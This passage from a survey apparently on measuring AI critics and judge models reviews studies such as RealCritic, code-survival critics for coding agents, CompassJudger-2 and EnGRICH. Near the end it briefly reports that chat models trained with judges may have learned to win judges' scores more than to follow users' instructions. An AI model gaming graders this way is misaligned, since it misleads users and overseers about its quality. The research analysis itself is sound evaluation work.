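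Another weakness of RealCritic is that a model can ignore the solution it is supposed to critique and solve the problem from scratch. Four of the six models would have scored higher that way, since they solved more problems alone than after critiquing another model's solution. Tang and colleagues told the models to go through the solution step by step, and a manual check of 100 critiques found that 98% did so. But a model may have worked out the answer before writing its critique, in which case the critique contributed nothing to the correction.

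To measure what a critique adds, researchers can have the same model repair the same answers with the critique, with no critique, and with a critique of an unrelated answer. Suppose a model fixes 40 of 100 wrong answers when told to try again, 45 with an unrelated critique, and 60 with the real one. The real critique then accounts for 15 to 20 of the 60 repairs. The unrelated critique controls for the hint that something is wrong, but it may also distract the model, so both comparisons are worth running.

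*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a more detailed control for critiques of video captions. Language models spoil one property of good human critiques at a time: accuracy, completeness, or advice on fixing the error. Comparing the resulting captions shows how much each property matters.

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether a model improved its summaries more with a critique than without one. It did, but only when it first wrote several critiques and picked the best. That takes extra computation, and the results seemed at least as good when the model instead made several revisions without a critique and kept the best one.

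The organisers of ICML credit Google's Paper Assistant Tool with helping authors fix gaps in their theory and run new experiments before submission. Authors improve their papers before a deadline anyway, so only a comparison with similar authors who didn't use the tool could show how much it helped.

### Critics trained on real outcomes

Developers also use critics to pick the best of several attempts at a task and to select training examples. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained critics for both purposes on about 150,000 pieces of work that AI coding agents had done for real users. Their main measure of success was *code survival*, the share of an agent's lines that remained in the final version of the change. Like developers' responses to OpenAI's code reviewer, code survival measures what people kept, which isn't always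 what was correct.

Only about 4% of the pieces of work had a survival figure, so Wang and colleagues had a language model label every piece for 24 features, mostly signs of trouble such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. Some critics learned to predict both these labels and survival.

Critics trained only on benchmark-style tasks, where success meant passing tests, couldn't predict outcomes in real projects. Their AUROC, the chance of scoring a random success above a random failure, was 0.45 for code survival, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best critic trained on real work reached 0.69.

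Wang and colleagues then had the critics choose among eight attempts at each of 148 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark described earlier. These were the problems, out of 500, on which some attempts succeeded and others failed.

| How the critic was trained | AUROC on these problems | Chose a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-style tasks only | 0.59 | 45.6% |
| Code survival only | 0.62 | 63.6% |
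| Exact survival share, plus the 24 features | 0.62 | 45.6% |
| Whether all the code survived, plus the 24 features | 0.62 | 73.8% |
| No critic (random choice) | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Three critics had the same AUROC, but when used to choose among eight attempts at the same problem, one helped a great deal and another did worse than random choice. This is possibly because AUROC also compares attempts at different problems, so a critic can do well on it by giving high scores to every attempt at an easy problem. That doesn't help in choosing among attempts at the same problem. This could explain why a critic was useless, but not why it did worse than chance.

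The best critic beat random choice by 15.9 points on the 148 problems where some of the eight attempts succeeded and others failed. On the other 352, all eight succeeded or all failed, so the choice made no difference. The gain over the whole benchmark would therefore be about 4.7 points.

The evidence on training is weaker. Wang and colleagues trained copies of a coding model on equal-sized sets of real work. The original model solved 46.6% of the benchmark's problems, copies trained on randomly chosen work solved 46.2%, and copies trained on the critic's choices solved 47.8%. The critic's gain over the original was only six problems, which could easily be luck. Copies trained on work whose code had fully survived solved 50.4%, so choosing work by its actual outcome was more useful than choosing it by the critic's predictions.

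### How well benchmark rank predicts usefulness

Few studies compare critics' benchmark scores directly with their usefulness. In *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), three chat models revised their answers using critiques from either RISE-Judge or the paper's own judge model, CompassJudger-2. The two judges scored similarly on RewardBench, which tests verdicts (88.2 for RISE-Judge and 91.0 for CompassJudger-2). But RISE-Judge's critiques made two of the chat models' answers worse, by about two points each, while CompassJudger-2's critiques improved all three models' answers by one to three points. JudgeBench, which has harder questions, would have been a better guide, because the judges' scores were much further apart there (40.5 and 63.1).

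Scores for verdicts can also hide large differences in the quality of critiques. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge with and without a reward for the quality of its reasons. Without the reward, accuracy on one benchmark fell only from 77.7% to 76.7%, but the share of correct verdicts that came with unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%.

Benchmark rank was a better predictor of chat model quality in another of their experiments, which used four judges to train copies of the same chat model. The judge with the highest average over seven benchmarks produced the best chat model on all three tests, and the judge with the lowest average produced the worst. The other two judges' averages differed by only 0.2 points, and on two of the tests the lower-scoring of these judges produced the better chat model.

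Even so, three of the four judges made the chat model worse at following precise instructions, on a test graded by a program. All four raised its scores on the other two tests, which a language model grades. The declines were small, but they could mean that the chat models learned to get high scores from judges more than to do what users asked.

These few comparisons suggest that a large lead on a benchmark resembling the intended use is a fair reason to expect a more useful critic, but that a lead of two or three points on a test of verdicts is not. Someone choosing a critic to help with repairs would learn more from a small trial with the people or models that will make the repairs.

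Such a trial usually needs its own answer key. Sandwiching relies on experts' answers, RealCritic on problems with known solutions, and most training experiments on benchmarks. If a critique leads someone to revise a proof of an open problem, a person or a proof assistant still has to check the revised proof. Researchers can instead test critics on problems with known answers and assume the results carry over, but the critics that Wang and colleagues trained on benchmark-style tasks did no better than guessing on real projects.
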